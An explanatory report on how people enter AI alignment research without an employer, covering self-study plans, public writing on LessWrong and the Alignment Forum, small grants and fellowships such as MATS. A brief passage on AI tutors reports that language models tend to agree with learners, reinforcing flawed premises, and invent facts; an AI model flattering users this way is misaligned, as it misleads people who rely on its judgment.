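# Entering AI alignment research independently: self-study, public writing and small grants

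## What the independent route is and how it arose

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that, in Paul Christiano's words, "robustly advance human interests" (*Funding for alignment research*, 2017). Some researchers are mathematicians working on abstract models of agents with goals, and others are programmers running experiments on the insides of current language models.

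Many alignment researchers have an employer or a university, but others start with neither. They study from public reading lists and textbooks, post their ideas and findings on open web forums, and live on savings or a small grant, usually for months rather than years. Most eventually look for a job, a fellowship or the means to found their own organisation, a step this report calls "conversion". Self-study, public writing, a small grant or savings, and conversion make up the independent route. These parts overlap a good deal. People often post for a year before they ask anyone for money, and keep studying long after they get it.

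Most of the writing appears on two linked websites. LessWrong, founded in 2009, is a public forum about human reasoning and decision-making that has also become one of the main places to discuss AI. Readers' votes on posts and comments add up to a score called karma. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team also runs, carries alignment research, and only members can post there directly. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, put the membership at 50 to 100 people and warned that even someone who works on alignment professionally might not qualify. Nonmembers post on LessWrong, and any Alignment Forum member can promote their posts to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, nonmembers have also been able to submit work for review and expect a decision within three days.

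For years, the best-known source of money for this route was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It belonged to EA Funds, a grant-making body of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their resources. The LTFF's managers announced its closure in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

### Two meanings of "independent"

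In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) pointed out that "independent" covers two things. One is self-employment, in which nobody hands out tasks and the researcher has to work out what is worth doing and why anyone should pay for it. The other is having one's own research agenda, meaning a stated set of problems, reasons for choosing them and a plan for tackling them. Wentworth was independent in both senses. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, got his first grant about a year later, and by 2021 was choosing his own problems and expecting to earn about $90,000 that year.

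Alex Turner set his own research agenda without being self-employed. In early 2019 he was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself with a teaching assistantship. In summer 2018 he had designed a way to measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit those changes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report lists $30,000 for him to spend more of his time on alignment. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager, recommended the grant even though he wrote that he thought this line of work was unlikely to make much progress on the core problems.

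Tegan McCaslin, by contrast, had no employer when the fund gave her $30,000 in the same round for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. She had recently left AI Impacts, a research organisation, and was looking for more senior researchers to work with or under. She told the fund that her focus would probably depend on whom she found. Wentworth's guide distinguishes such people from its main audience. Someone with a mentor, or a contractor for an alignment organisation, may be self-employed on paper while somebody else partly sets their direction.

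Researchers can also choose self-employment for practical reasons rather than for intellectual freedom. In a comment on Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022), Steven Byrnes said he had worked independently because he did not want to move to another city, and few if any of the organisations that might have hired him took remote workers.

The two kinds of independence bring different difficulties. Researchers without an employer have to find an income, while those with an unfamiliar agenda have to persuade strangers that the problem deserves attention, even if they have a salary. Someone who is independent in both senses has to do that persuading to get an income.

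### Compared with a doctorate, a job and a fellowship

In 2022 Hobbhahn, who had been doing independent research alongside a doctorate for about a year, described academia, industry and independent work as the three usual options. Fellowships have since grown enough to count as a fourth. These are fixed-term programmes that give newcomers a mentor, peers and usually a stipend. The one mentioned most often is MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a selective AI safety research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London.

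| | Who pays | Who supervises | Who chooses the problem | What credential results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent route | A grant-maker, or the researcher's own savings | Nobody, unless the researcher arranges it | The researcher, though a funder has to find the plan plausible | None by default |
| Doctorate | A university, a research grant or a scholarship | A faculty adviser | Student and adviser, usually within the adviser's field | A degree |
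| Job | The employer | A manager or senior researcher | Mostly the employer | An employment record, often with publications |
| Fellowship | The programme | A mentor, usually every week | Mentor, fellow or both, depending on the mentor | A place in a selective programme, and a mentor who can vouch for the fellow |

Funding for independent research comes for short periods. Christiano offered $10,000 a month for between one and twelve months. Doctoral students can usually count on several years of support, sometimes from outside the university. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, backed machine learning students at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon in 2018. Fellowships are short but well funded. MATS offers the cohort starting in January 2027 a stipend of $19,200, a further $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* grant list includes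 $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year building technical skills.

The independent route differs from the others most in how much supervision it offers. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps when the work stalls. Funders of independent researchers have tended to offer much less, sometimes on principle. Christiano thought that detailed oversight and roadmaps often do not help open-ended research, and promised to pay people for whatever they got done. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund arranged for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, to assess the work of three of its grantees, though this was closer to an evaluation than to ongoing supervision.

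The routes differ less clearly in who chooses the research problem than the table suggests. Turner chose his own topic during his doctorate. At MATS, the choice depends on the stream, the group of projects under one mentor or team. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. In another, on keeping control of AI systems that might misbehave, the mentor proposes several projects and also listens to pitches. In a third, on the theory of agents, mentor and fellows choose a topic together through discussion, ideally by the second week. A fellow's say in the choice may therefore range from about that of a junior employee to nearly that of someone working alone.

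That leaves the credential, a degree or job title that shows a stranger somebody has already checked this person's work. In independent research, Hobbhahn wrote, "you basically have to make the certificate yourself". People in the field use "legibility" to mean how easily a funder or employer who has never met someone can judge that person's skill and plan from the evidence available. The other three routes provide much of that evidence along the way. On the independent route it has to come from posts, code, results and the opinions of people who have read them, so writing in public takes up far more of an independent researcher's time than an employee's.

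### How the route came about

In the mid-2010s, few places employed people to work on alignment. MIRI did, as did a couple of university centres at Oxford and Berkeley and small teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center date from 2021. Philanthropic money existed, but the largest public competition was for people who already had a post, so it was little use to a programmer with no affiliation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced a multi-million-dollar programme in January 2015, and its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* again offered money to researchers in academic and other nonprofit institutions.

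Christiano's 2017 offer was one of the early exceptions. He planned to give out about $120,000 that year for independent alignment research, and applications could be as short as a paragraph. He expected to fund topics outside typical machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds. He also told readers that many of them should turn down this kind of funding and pursue a conventional career.

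Larger sums followed in 2018, when the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, budgeted $750,000 for grants to individuals who could manage with less oversight than an ordinary contractor. A full-time grantee could draw a salary of up to $150,000 a year. BERI accepted that exploratory projects would often fail, but it kept the right to ask for the money back from anyone who had made no strong effort and learned little. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had existed since 2017, invited small projects to apply in the autumn of 2018. Its *November 2018* (2018) report counts more than 50 such applications within a very short window. The fund paid out $95,500 to a summer school, a forecasting community, a one-day meeting and two established organisations, so nobody was yet living on its grants while doing their own research.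 In April 2019, after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the fund made 21 grants, six of which, worth $150,000 together, supported individuals in independent research or self-study.

The forum side of the route developed in the same months. The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, replacing an older and narrower site that MIRI had maintained. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. Established researchers wanted a place to talk among themselves, and newcomers needed somewhere to "prove themselves". To serve both groups, everything on the Alignment Forum would be copied to LessWrong, where anyone could join in, and members could promote the best of LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. The software would recommend frequently promoted writers to the moderators as possible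 members.

Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, was also the LTFF manager who backed Turner. He supported the grant partly because Turner had used LessWrong to review mathematics textbooks, ask what to study next, and post his own ideas early for criticism. The route in its familiar form seems to date from about this point, because a stranger could now publish on a site that grant-makers read and then ask them for several months' living costs.

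Since then, the alternatives and funding available to newcomers have changed more than the independent route itself. By late 2022 Hobbhahn could name half a dozen courses, camps and fellowships for newcomers, and he thought most people who worked independently would do so only temporarily, perhaps for half a year before applying to an organisation. MATS, one of the programmes on his list, reported in its call for the summer 2026 cohort that it had taken 446 fellows in four years. That cohort was to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS moved to three cohorts annually the same year. Funding also became easier to find. The LTFF's managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that AI safety had few other funders when the fund began, whereas by 2026 several ran large programmes, some of them specifically for people changing career. EA Funds opened a successor,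 the Transformative AI Fund, which still makes small grants to individuals. People who set out alone in 2018 often had no alternative, whereas those who do so now have usually considered a fellowship first, and quite possibly applied to one.

### An invented example

Ruth, an invented example, is a 28-year-old programmer in Leeds who reads about alignment in the evenings. Over eight months she takes an online course, works through a linear algebra textbook, and then tries to reproduce a published paper's results on her own computer. This is upskilling, which is study meant to build ability rather than to produce a new finding.

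Her first LessWrong post summarises the paper and gets a few votes. The second describes where her results differed from the paper's when she tried to reproduce it. One of the paper's authors replies, they argue for a week, and a member promotes the post to the Alignment Forum.

She plans six months of work on the discrepancy and asks a fund for £25,000, giving the author as a reference. Eleven weeks later the fund offers £18,000. With her savings, that gives her ten months of runway (the time she can live on money already in hand), and she resigns from her job.

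By the third month she is stuck. Nobody is scheduled to check on her work, and she loses five weeks to a method that a colleague would have quickly talked her out of. She makes progress again after another independent researcher, whom she calls every two weeks, persuades her to narrow the question.

In the seventh month Ruth publishes a modest result and applies for a fellowship, two jobs and a second grant. The fellowship might accept her, and her mentor there might later recommend her to an organisation that hires her. Or all four applications could be rejected, and in the tenth month she could return to programming with her savings gone and only three public posts published. Anyone deciding whether to fund her would want to know how often each outcome happens, and whether she should have applied for the fellowship before she resigned.

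## Learning the field without a teacher

Ruth spent eight months on a course, a textbook and somebody else's paper before she attempted original research. Hobbhahn would call those months upskilling rather than research. The two overlap, since attempting research is one way to get better at it, but he thinks people should decide how much of each they want before starting independent work. People who ask him about independent research often realise during the conversation that they would rather understand and reproduce existing work first.

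Beginners who skip that step tend to stall. Jozdien, a LessWrong user who commented on Hobbhahn's post, tried to produce something entirely original from the start. The attempt brought useful feedback, but Jozdien did not yet know the field well enough to tell which ideas were new or which parts of a problem were likely to be hard. Jozdien became discouraged and then procrastinated for a long time.

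In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback. Someone who writes and runs an experiment usually gets it within minutes or hours. Learning when to abandon a project takes weeks of feedback, and learning to come up with good ideas takes months. A beginner who insists on an original idea is therefore starting with the slowest skill to learn. Nanda advises beginners to "cheat" by borrowing an idea, for example by extending a published paper, and to practise the faster skills on that.

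A grant doesn't remove the difficulty. Hobbhahn describes how he thinks a funded first project usually goes. The proposal looks plausible to a funder with general knowledge of alignment, and the early work goes well. Then the researcher runs into obstacles, narrows the project, finds even that too ambitious, and narrows it again. When the money runs out, they publish an unfinished piece of the original plan and feel dissatisfied with it.

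### Studying for theoretical work

Wentworth wrote his *Study Guide* in 2021 for students who want to do roughly what he does, which is mathematical research on agents, drawing on several sciences. He argues for a broad education because if a field's usual tools were enough, its central problems would no longer be mysterious. The missing tools probably come from other fields, and nobody knows in advance which ones. So he recommends studying many subjects, most of them in little depth. After one or two encounters with a subject, people know roughly what it is good for and can look up the rest when they need it.

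Wentworth's list of foundations consists of programming in at least three very different languages, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, multivariate calculus, convex optimisation, probability, microeconomics and proof-writing. He then describes an imaginary degree in agency and alignment, which includes causal models, information theory, machine learning built from scratch, algorithms, game theory, control theory, biology and statistical mechanics. Linear algebra alone took him three textbooks and two courses, followed by two more courses on linear systems. He tells readers that they "absolutely do not need to study all of this", because each subject is useful by itself.

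Wentworth sets no timetable, but he suggests that learners check their understanding by keeping a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. He also offers a puzzle for people who want to work out market theory for themselves. N economists each bring a basket of goods and a set of preferences to a bar, and the learner has to work out who ends up with what. In standard notation, economist *i* starts with goods *eᵢ* and, at prices *p*, chooses a bundle *xᵢ* that maximises the utility *uᵢ(xᵢ)* without costing more than the starting goods are worth, so *p·xᵢ ≤ p·eᵢ*. The learner has to find prices at which the chosen bundles add up to the goods that exist, Σ*xᵢ* = Σ*eᵢ*. Someone who has only read about constrained optimisation will probably get stuck fairly quickly.

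Several readers thought the list was too long. One commenter called it a recipe for a home-made doctoral programme and recommended finding a mentor who could say which parts to skip. A reader who had spent about a year building their skills objected instead to the order. This reader thought people should look at the subproblems that others have already isolated, make some progress on one, and then learn the mathematics it turns out to need. For example, a researcher who wants an AI system to be "conservative" in some useful sense has to decide what conservatism means and whether it is worth having before any mathematics can help, and textbooks on economics or dynamical systems give little practice at that.

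For someone living on savings, the objection about order seems right. The list makes more sense for the students Wentworth was addressing, who have several years of courses to choose anyway. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he advises people with a broad technical background to take a stab at the problem and see how it goes, and does not tell them to finish the list first. He guessed that someone with his 2018 level of knowledge who had already decided to enter the field could get a first grant in a few months. Others have used the guide selectively. *A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research* describes a self-taught learner picking the topics that sounded interesting from Wentworth's guide and a similar one by MIRI.

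Experienced people also disagree about whether beginners should do this kind of work at all. Richard Ngo, who writes on alignment and AI governance, sees many junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research". In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he tells them to assume that such work is useless until it ends in code or a proof, and that they will have to write the code or proof themselves. He makes a partial exception for work on how AI might cause a catastrophe. He also lists Wentworth's main project, a theory of why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, among the directions he thinks newcomers overrate. A student who follows the *Study Guide* is therefore betting on a kind of research as well as a way of learning.

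### Studying for experimental work

Experimental work needs much less preparation. Ngo says that people from physics and mathematics often expect to spend a long time on theoretical foundations, but that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He considers programming a much more important prerequisite. Nanda and Jess Smith wrote in an earlier guide to interpretability prerequisites that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need.

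For practice, Ngo mainly recommends structured coding courses and replicating published papers. Replicating a paper involves implementing its algorithm, debugging the code, and deciding whether any remaining difference from the published result matters. Learners without a teacher can also use the original numbers to check whether they are on the right track. Once the result holds up, they can try to improve the method, and the exercise starts to become research.

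The most detailed plan is Nanda's, which he last revised in September 2025. It covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models by examining the numbers inside them. He allows at most a month for the basics. In that time the learner builds a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) from scratch, gets comfortable with vectors and matrices, and learns a handful of techniques well enough to code them on GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model. One technique is activation patching, in which the researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether certain information can be read from the model's internal values.

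Nanda includes an exercise in which learners can see for themselves whether they have succeeded. They collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, run them through the model, and record the internal values *h* at a middle layer. They then compute

*v* = mean(*h* on happy prompts) − mean(*h* on sad prompts)

and add *v* to the model's internal values while it writes new text. A second language model rates how happy the text sounds. If the ratings don't go up, something is wrong with the code or with the learner's understanding of it.

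After the first month, Nanda recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each, such as repeating a known result on a newer model. He wants learners to spend at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked and what they would do differently. A full-time learner on this schedule starts longer projects about two months in, although Nanda assumes the learner already knows basic Python and is familiar with the main ideas of machine learning. He also warns against spending those months reading, which he thinks is a common mistake among people with an academic background.

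Newcomers can often try a small experiment before choosing a subfield. A recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks comparing research agendas before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably teach them more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading and thinking. The graduate recognised the problem, having repeatedly followed links from one piece of career advice to the next and changed plans each time. *Retrospective: 12 (sic) Months Since MIRI* describes a former MIRI researcher's similar experience. During a month at ARENA, an in-person course in alignment engineering, they had accumulated ideas but written little code. A weekend of programming with a researcher from Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, produced a rough first version and made the next steps obvious.

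People who learn alone can also prepare for a field that has since moved on. Nanda describes interpretability as prone to fads, and newcomers may mistake an old fad for current work because the papers are still easy to find. He no longer recommends studying toy models trained on artificial tasks, which he used to do himself. He is also wary of small refinements to sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal values into more interpretable parts. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now thinks this is basically doomed and that researchers should seek partial understanding with practical uses. Someone working through the exercises in an older guide would not learn about these changes.

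### A software engineer's five months, and the year after

*Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, written by a software engineer in late 2022, describes the best-documented case of upskilling on a grant. The engineer had a computer science degree with little mathematics from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, and three and a half years of work experience, partly at Amazon. Their only machine learning experience was half of an online course. The Long-Term Future Fund paid them 75% of their previous contractor income, plus money for tutors and computing.

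The engineer had planned about 25 hours of concentrated study a week and managed about 20, ranging from around 15 in the worst weeks to about 30 in the best. Over five months, that came to a little more than 400 hours. In that time they learned a first course in linear algebra and some basic probability solidly, and some calculus poorly by their own account. They reproduced several algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and built a transformer from scratch. They also got through about three quarters of the materials from MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp for alignment. Part of the five months overlapped with the training phase of MATS, so not everything on their list was due to the grant.

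The original plan put most of the mathematics first. People at AI Safety Support, which helps newcomers, and at laboratories the engineer hoped to join persuaded them to drop many of the prerequisites. The engineer had expected to need a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, but this turned out to be "very far from true". Tutors helped with mathematics, reinforcement learning and the bootcamp exercises. After a couple of months, the engineer saw that language models were becoming more important and switched to studying transformers. The plan had left time to choose a subfield later, so this didn't break any promise to the fund. The engineer doubts that MATS would have accepted them without the switch.

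MATS did accept them, for two months in Berkeley. The sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, is mostly about what went wrong afterwards. The engineer had cared more about getting into MATS than about answering any particular question, and so had applied to many mentors. Two offered places. One worked on evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. The engineer turned her down, doubting that governments or companies would act on the results, and only later learned that her team had been testing GPT-4 before its release. The other mentor's projects were not ready at first, and the engineer spent much of the time in Berkeley trying to catch up in mathematics with people who had competed in olympiads.

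The engineer then moved to interpretability, shortly before GPT-4 came out and public interest in evaluations grew. They applied to MATS again, this time to work under Nanda, and the application included a two-week research sprint with a partner. After a week, the partner was clearly doing most of the work and decided that each of them should build on it alone. The engineer gave up within days, having already accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project.

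That project went badly too, until the engineer stopped trying to do the analysis and took over programming tasks that their collaborator, Joseph Bloom, had been putting off. The engineer explains the improvement with comparative advantage, the economic idea that two people can both gain from dividing work even when one is better at all of it. If Bloom is five times as productive as the engineer at research and twice as productive at programming, an hour of the engineer's programming saves Bloom half an hour. In that time, Bloom can do as much research as the engineer would in two and a half hours.

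Toward the end of 2023 the engineer applied for jobs in evaluations, got a long way through Apollo's hiring process, and then received an offer from the British government's AI task force. They won it with software engineering skills they had before the grant and experience with language models they gained during and after it. Much of the mathematics played no obvious part, though the linear algebra helped with interpretability. This is one person's account of a grant that worked out, and people whose grants led nowhere have less reason to write a follow-up. Still, much of the eventual benefit in this case came from changes to the study plan, often prompted by other people.

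### When to give up on a project

The engineer stayed with interpretability for months after it had stopped going well, partly because the money was already committed. Nanda's advice would probably have got them out sooner. After the small projects, he tells learners to work in sprints of one to two weeks and decide at the end of each whether to continue. By default they should move on, unless the project seems truly promising. Beginners usually choose their first ideas badly, so he would rather they fail at several short projects than at one long one. Within a sprint, he suggests trying another approach after five hours without learning anything, and seriously considering another project after two days of this.

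An independent researcher who got a first AI security paper into a peer-reviewed workshop in 2026 thinks people like them should not move on when a project becomes difficult. The paper took about eight months: two weeks to check that the idea was feasible, about four months to build the system and collect results, and another four to write. The researcher had previously dropped projects once they became difficult, and blames this habit for their earlier lack of results. In their experience, researchers learn why a problem is hard by failing at it, and those who leave at that point don't use what they learned. They recommend choosing one narrow problem and staying with it, because a newcomer can reach expert-level knowledge of a tiny area in weeks or months.

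These positions overlap more than they seem to. Nanda also warns against switching so often that a learner never practices getting unstuck, and his default allows a good project to run for months. The workshop author's two-week feasibility check closely resembles one of Nanda's sprints. They disagree about what to do when progress stops mid-project and the reason is unclear. Persisting wastes months if the idea is bad, but if the idea is fine and the researcher lacks a skill, leaving means meeting the same obstacle in the next project.

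A beginner often cannot tell whether a project is worth saving. Nanda has supervised many fellows and seen many projects fail, but MATS selects those fellows carefully, and they have a mentor to tell them when a project is worth saving. The workshop author has worked without a mentor but is generalising from one successful paper. They also had a collaborator and considered it very important to explain their thinking to another person, so persistence may not fully explain the paper's success.

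In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, an engineer favours first projects of one to two months over ones of six months or more. Short projects also suit people with few resources, because a large laboratory can publish a similar experiment at any time and make months of work redundant. The engineer advises getting the idea approved by senior researchers or the wider community first, and specialising afterwards. That seems a sensible default. During a project, Hobbhahn asks how likely further work is to change his final decision, a question he takes from grant-making. He drops a project when he already knows that it wouldn't be worth much even if it succeeded.

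### AI assistants as tutors

Someone studying alone in 2018 could wait days for a forum reply about a confusing equation, whereas a language model now answers in seconds and takes as many follow-up questions as the learner has. Nanda wrote in 2025 that these models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, and that people who don't use them constantly while learning are missing out. He thought one cohort of his MATS fellows was strikingly better at research than the cohort six months earlier, and attributed a good part of this to better AI models for coding. This was his impression as a mentor, and the difference may partly reflect who was in each cohort.

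He recommends that learners use the models actively, by giving the model the paper they are reading, explaining the argument back to it in their own words and asking what they got wrong. They can also ask it for exercises, or for coding problems with blanks to fill in and tests to check the answers. When they survey an unfamiliar literature, a model with web search can find related work and reduce the risk of repeating a recently published experiment.

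The main danger of learning from language models is that they tend to agree with the person asking, and learners without a supervisor may hear no other opinion. The workshop author relied on them, found that they reinforced flawed premises, and lost a significant amount of time. Nanda suggests pretending that the work belongs to someone else. A learner might write that a friend wants brutally honest criticism, or that they saw a claim online and suspect it is wrong, so that agreeing with the user means finding fault. Nanda doesn't claim that this is reliable, and when he suggests using the same trick to attack one's own research results, he adds that it probably won't work but might help.

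Models also invent facts. Nanda suggests asking for supporting quotations and checking them, or giving one model's answer to another for criticism. He thinks a point is probably real if two models make it independently. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because different companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can make the same mistake.

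A learner who has AI write the code can finish every exercise in a course without learning to program, and this is easy to miss. For tutorials, Nanda recommends using AI only as a tutor in a chat window, with no copying and pasting. For research, he recommends using AI coding tools heavily but rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing, in case a bug in the AI's code produced the result.

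His comments on particular products are out of date, as he expected. In 2025 he and one of his former fellows preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro for learning, partly because its long, simple explanations suited beginners, but all the models they compared now have successors. Later models make fewer elementary mistakes, which may make the remaining mistakes harder for a beginner to spot.

### What the experiments cost

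Whether someone can do experiments at home depends mostly on the model's size and whether they need to train it. At the usual precision, each of a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes two bytes of memory. GPT-2 Small, with about 124 million parameters, needs roughly a quarter of a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with 9 billion parameters needs about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful gaming computer. One with 405 billion needs about 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres can hold.

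Nanda suggests starting on Google Colab, which provides a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs neural networks, through a web browser. Its limits soon become a nuisance, and he then recommends renting GPUs by the hour from a company such as RunPod or the cheaper Vast.ai. The cost depends heavily on the project. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, forty hours of use during a two-week sprint would cost $80, while a three-day training run on eight GPUs would cost $1,152. A beginner who finds a mistake may have to repeat the run. Nanda tells newcomers to avoid projects that need a lot of computing. He also thinks a subscription to a good AI assistant, about $20 a month when he wrote, is worth paying for.

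None of this requires a university or an employer, and some larger models are available too. A programming library called nnsight lets people examine the internals of certain models that run on someone else's machines, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors trace how a model arrived at an answer, and they don't have to rent anything to use it. Researchers who only need a model's replies can pay per use through a service like OpenRouter, where one account gives access to most of the important models.

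People without an institution usually need a grant or a fellowship to run larger experiments. The software engineer asked the Long-Term Future Fund for computing money along with living costs. AI Safety Support held the computing money and the tutoring budget and gave the engineer a card to spend them, so neither counted as the engineer's taxable income. MATS fellows get a computing budget larger than their stipend.

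Cost also influences what independent researchers work on. Ngo thought interpretability was much easier outside the big laboratories than scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A commenter on Nanda's guide agreed that beginners should avoid expensive training runs, but added that employers particularly value people who have trained models across many GPUs, because large clusters are hard to work with and few people have had the chance to learn how.

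## Public writing as a substitute for credentials

When an applicant has no relevant degree or former supervisor, a grant-maker can still read her posts. It is hard to write well about alignment without understanding it, and readers can check whether the author knows what others have tried and whether the argument holds up. The comments are often more revealing, because they show how the author reacts when somebody finds a mistake. If a researcher the grant-maker respects has argued with her for a week, the grant-maker can read the whole exchange.

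How far a post should change a grant-maker's mind depends on how often people who couldn't do the research manage to write one like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in ten can do good research. Half of the capable applicants have written a post of a certain quality, and so have 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with such a post is capable are

(1/9) × (0.50/0.05) = 10/9,

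which is a chance of about 53%, up from 10%. If the others were just as likely to have written such a post, it would leave the chance at 10%.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth summarised the view of Habryka, then one of the LTFF's managers, that successful applicants usually had at least one of three kinds of evidence. Some wrote an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy for working on it. Some had a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted. Others had visible work online, typically LessWrong posts and comments, that showed the same understanding and strategy.

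Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on visible work. Few people write an application that is convincing on its own, partly because they write it like an academic grant proposal. Habryka wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him about what they planned to do. Anyone can start posting, but getting a reference requires already knowing the right people. Over time, posting also helps with applications and references, because writers learn from the comments how to explain their plans and get to know people who could vouch for them. Wentworth warned that this takes quite a while, especially for people who live far from the San Francisco Bay Area.

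He gave this advice in 2021 as someone the fund had paid, and he called it speculative. The LTFF is now closing. The new team at the Transformative AI Fund will still get applications from people they have never met, but they may weigh the evidence differently.

### What persuasive posts contain

According to Wentworth, people trying to enter the field most often go wrong by having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are or how their work would help with them. He recommends an exercise that comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who began eating lunch with the chemists there. Hamming first asked them what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important.

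Newcomers to alignment can ask themselves what the field's most important problems are and how they are going to solve them. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was complaining of too few good projects, Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could answer clearly got funding. He also thought that people could get funded without such an answer, and quoted Steven Byrnes, who had started out hoping only to make minor contributions.

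Wentworth wants authors to describe the thinking that actually led them to their research strategy, including intuitions they can't fully defend. Arguments they come up with afterwards don't make the choice any better. Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is, so an author can't assume that readers will see why a question matters. Wentworth compares the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because there was no shared body of belief.

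Ruth's second post, for instance, would be more persuasive if it did more than report that her numbers differ from the published ones. She could explain that other researchers use the method to look for signs of deception in AI models, that the method seems to fail on longer prompts, and that she picked this discrepancy over two others because it would affect the most existing work. A grant-maker could then see how she chooses problems, which matters more for a six-month grant than whether she got one replication right.

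Wentworth recommends using examples at every stage and opening a post with them, before the general explanation. Even readers with extensive technical training often skip dense mathematics. He advises theorists to sketch an experiment that could test their idea, and experimenters to sketch the theory behind their work.

Wentworth also tells newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack. His own work draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he suggests evolutionary biology and user interface design as other rich sources. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi observed that people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" usually end up in the most obvious one. An idea that requires only programming, some machine learning and a few popular blogs has probably occurred to someone already, though Wentworth still thinks it is worth writing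 up. One reader asked whether this meant studying geology rather than economics, because fewer alignment researchers know any geology. The answer was to study whatever seems useful for the problem, since that tends to make people's knowledge different enough anyway.

A reader with savings asked how many weeks of work he should do before applying to a fund if he wanted less than a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, and suggested eight. People who replied estimated 12 to 16 weeks and said that writing up his process mattered more than writing up his results.

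### Getting past the moderators

LessWrong's moderators read every user's first post and comment before it appears. In their message to first-time posters, they describe LessWrong as somewhere between a forum and a university or academic journal, and a first post as "a bit like an application". They want the main point in the first couple of paragraphs and some response to existing counterarguments, and hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard. New users start with a limit of three comments a day and one post a week.

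The moderators introduced much of this in 2023, when many people were arriving because of AI. At one point that year, they were rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met their standard. They publish what they reject on a separate page, without the author's name, so that anyone can check their decisions. They argued in LessWrong's *New Rejected Content Section* that this should make newcomers less afraid to post, because a rejected author gets a quick explanation from the moderators instead of downvotes from many readers. They also suggested writing something short first. The LessWrong rejection notice for AI posts repeats that advice, asking for the author's strongest argument rather than a long, comprehensive essay, and notes that this differs from academic norms.

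One user said that comparing a first post to an application would make them put off posting for too long and discard ideas that were good enough. Another replied that this was the intention. Raemon, a moderator, was less happy with this effect, because the people who read such warnings most carefully may also be the most likely to write something good. Nervous newcomers can start in the monthly open threads, where the bar is much lower.

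In 2026 a newcomer submitted a post to LessWrong arguing that nobody needs a place in a programme to do safety research. Nearly every programme they applied to had rejected them, but they kept working on ideas from the applications. A test task from SPAR, a mentored research programme, led to a workshop paper at NeurIPS, and reading for another application led to one at ICML. Both are major machine learning conferences. LessWrong marked the post as not quite meeting its bar for new users.

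Much of the post describes how applications, work tests and interviews go, which the author concedes is well known, and it contains little about what either paper found. A short post about one result would have been more useful for judging the author's research. The moderators' decision therefore doesn't show that the author is a poor researcher, and by the author's own account, workshop reviewers had twice judged the research favorably.

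Readers vote on a post after it is published. The LessWrong guide for new users advises voting a post up to see more like it and down to see less. Votes from people with more karma count for more. Someone whose karma falls below zero, or who has several posts in a row voted down, goes back to having their submissions reviewed.

### Reaching the Alignment Forum

Newcomers who don't want to wait for a member to promote their post can submit it to the Alignment Forum for review. The post appears on LessWrong straight away, and the administrators can use the reaction there to help decide whether to accept it. They give authors of rejected posts an explanation of at least one sentence. If the post is accepted, its author can answer comments on it directly, even without being a member.

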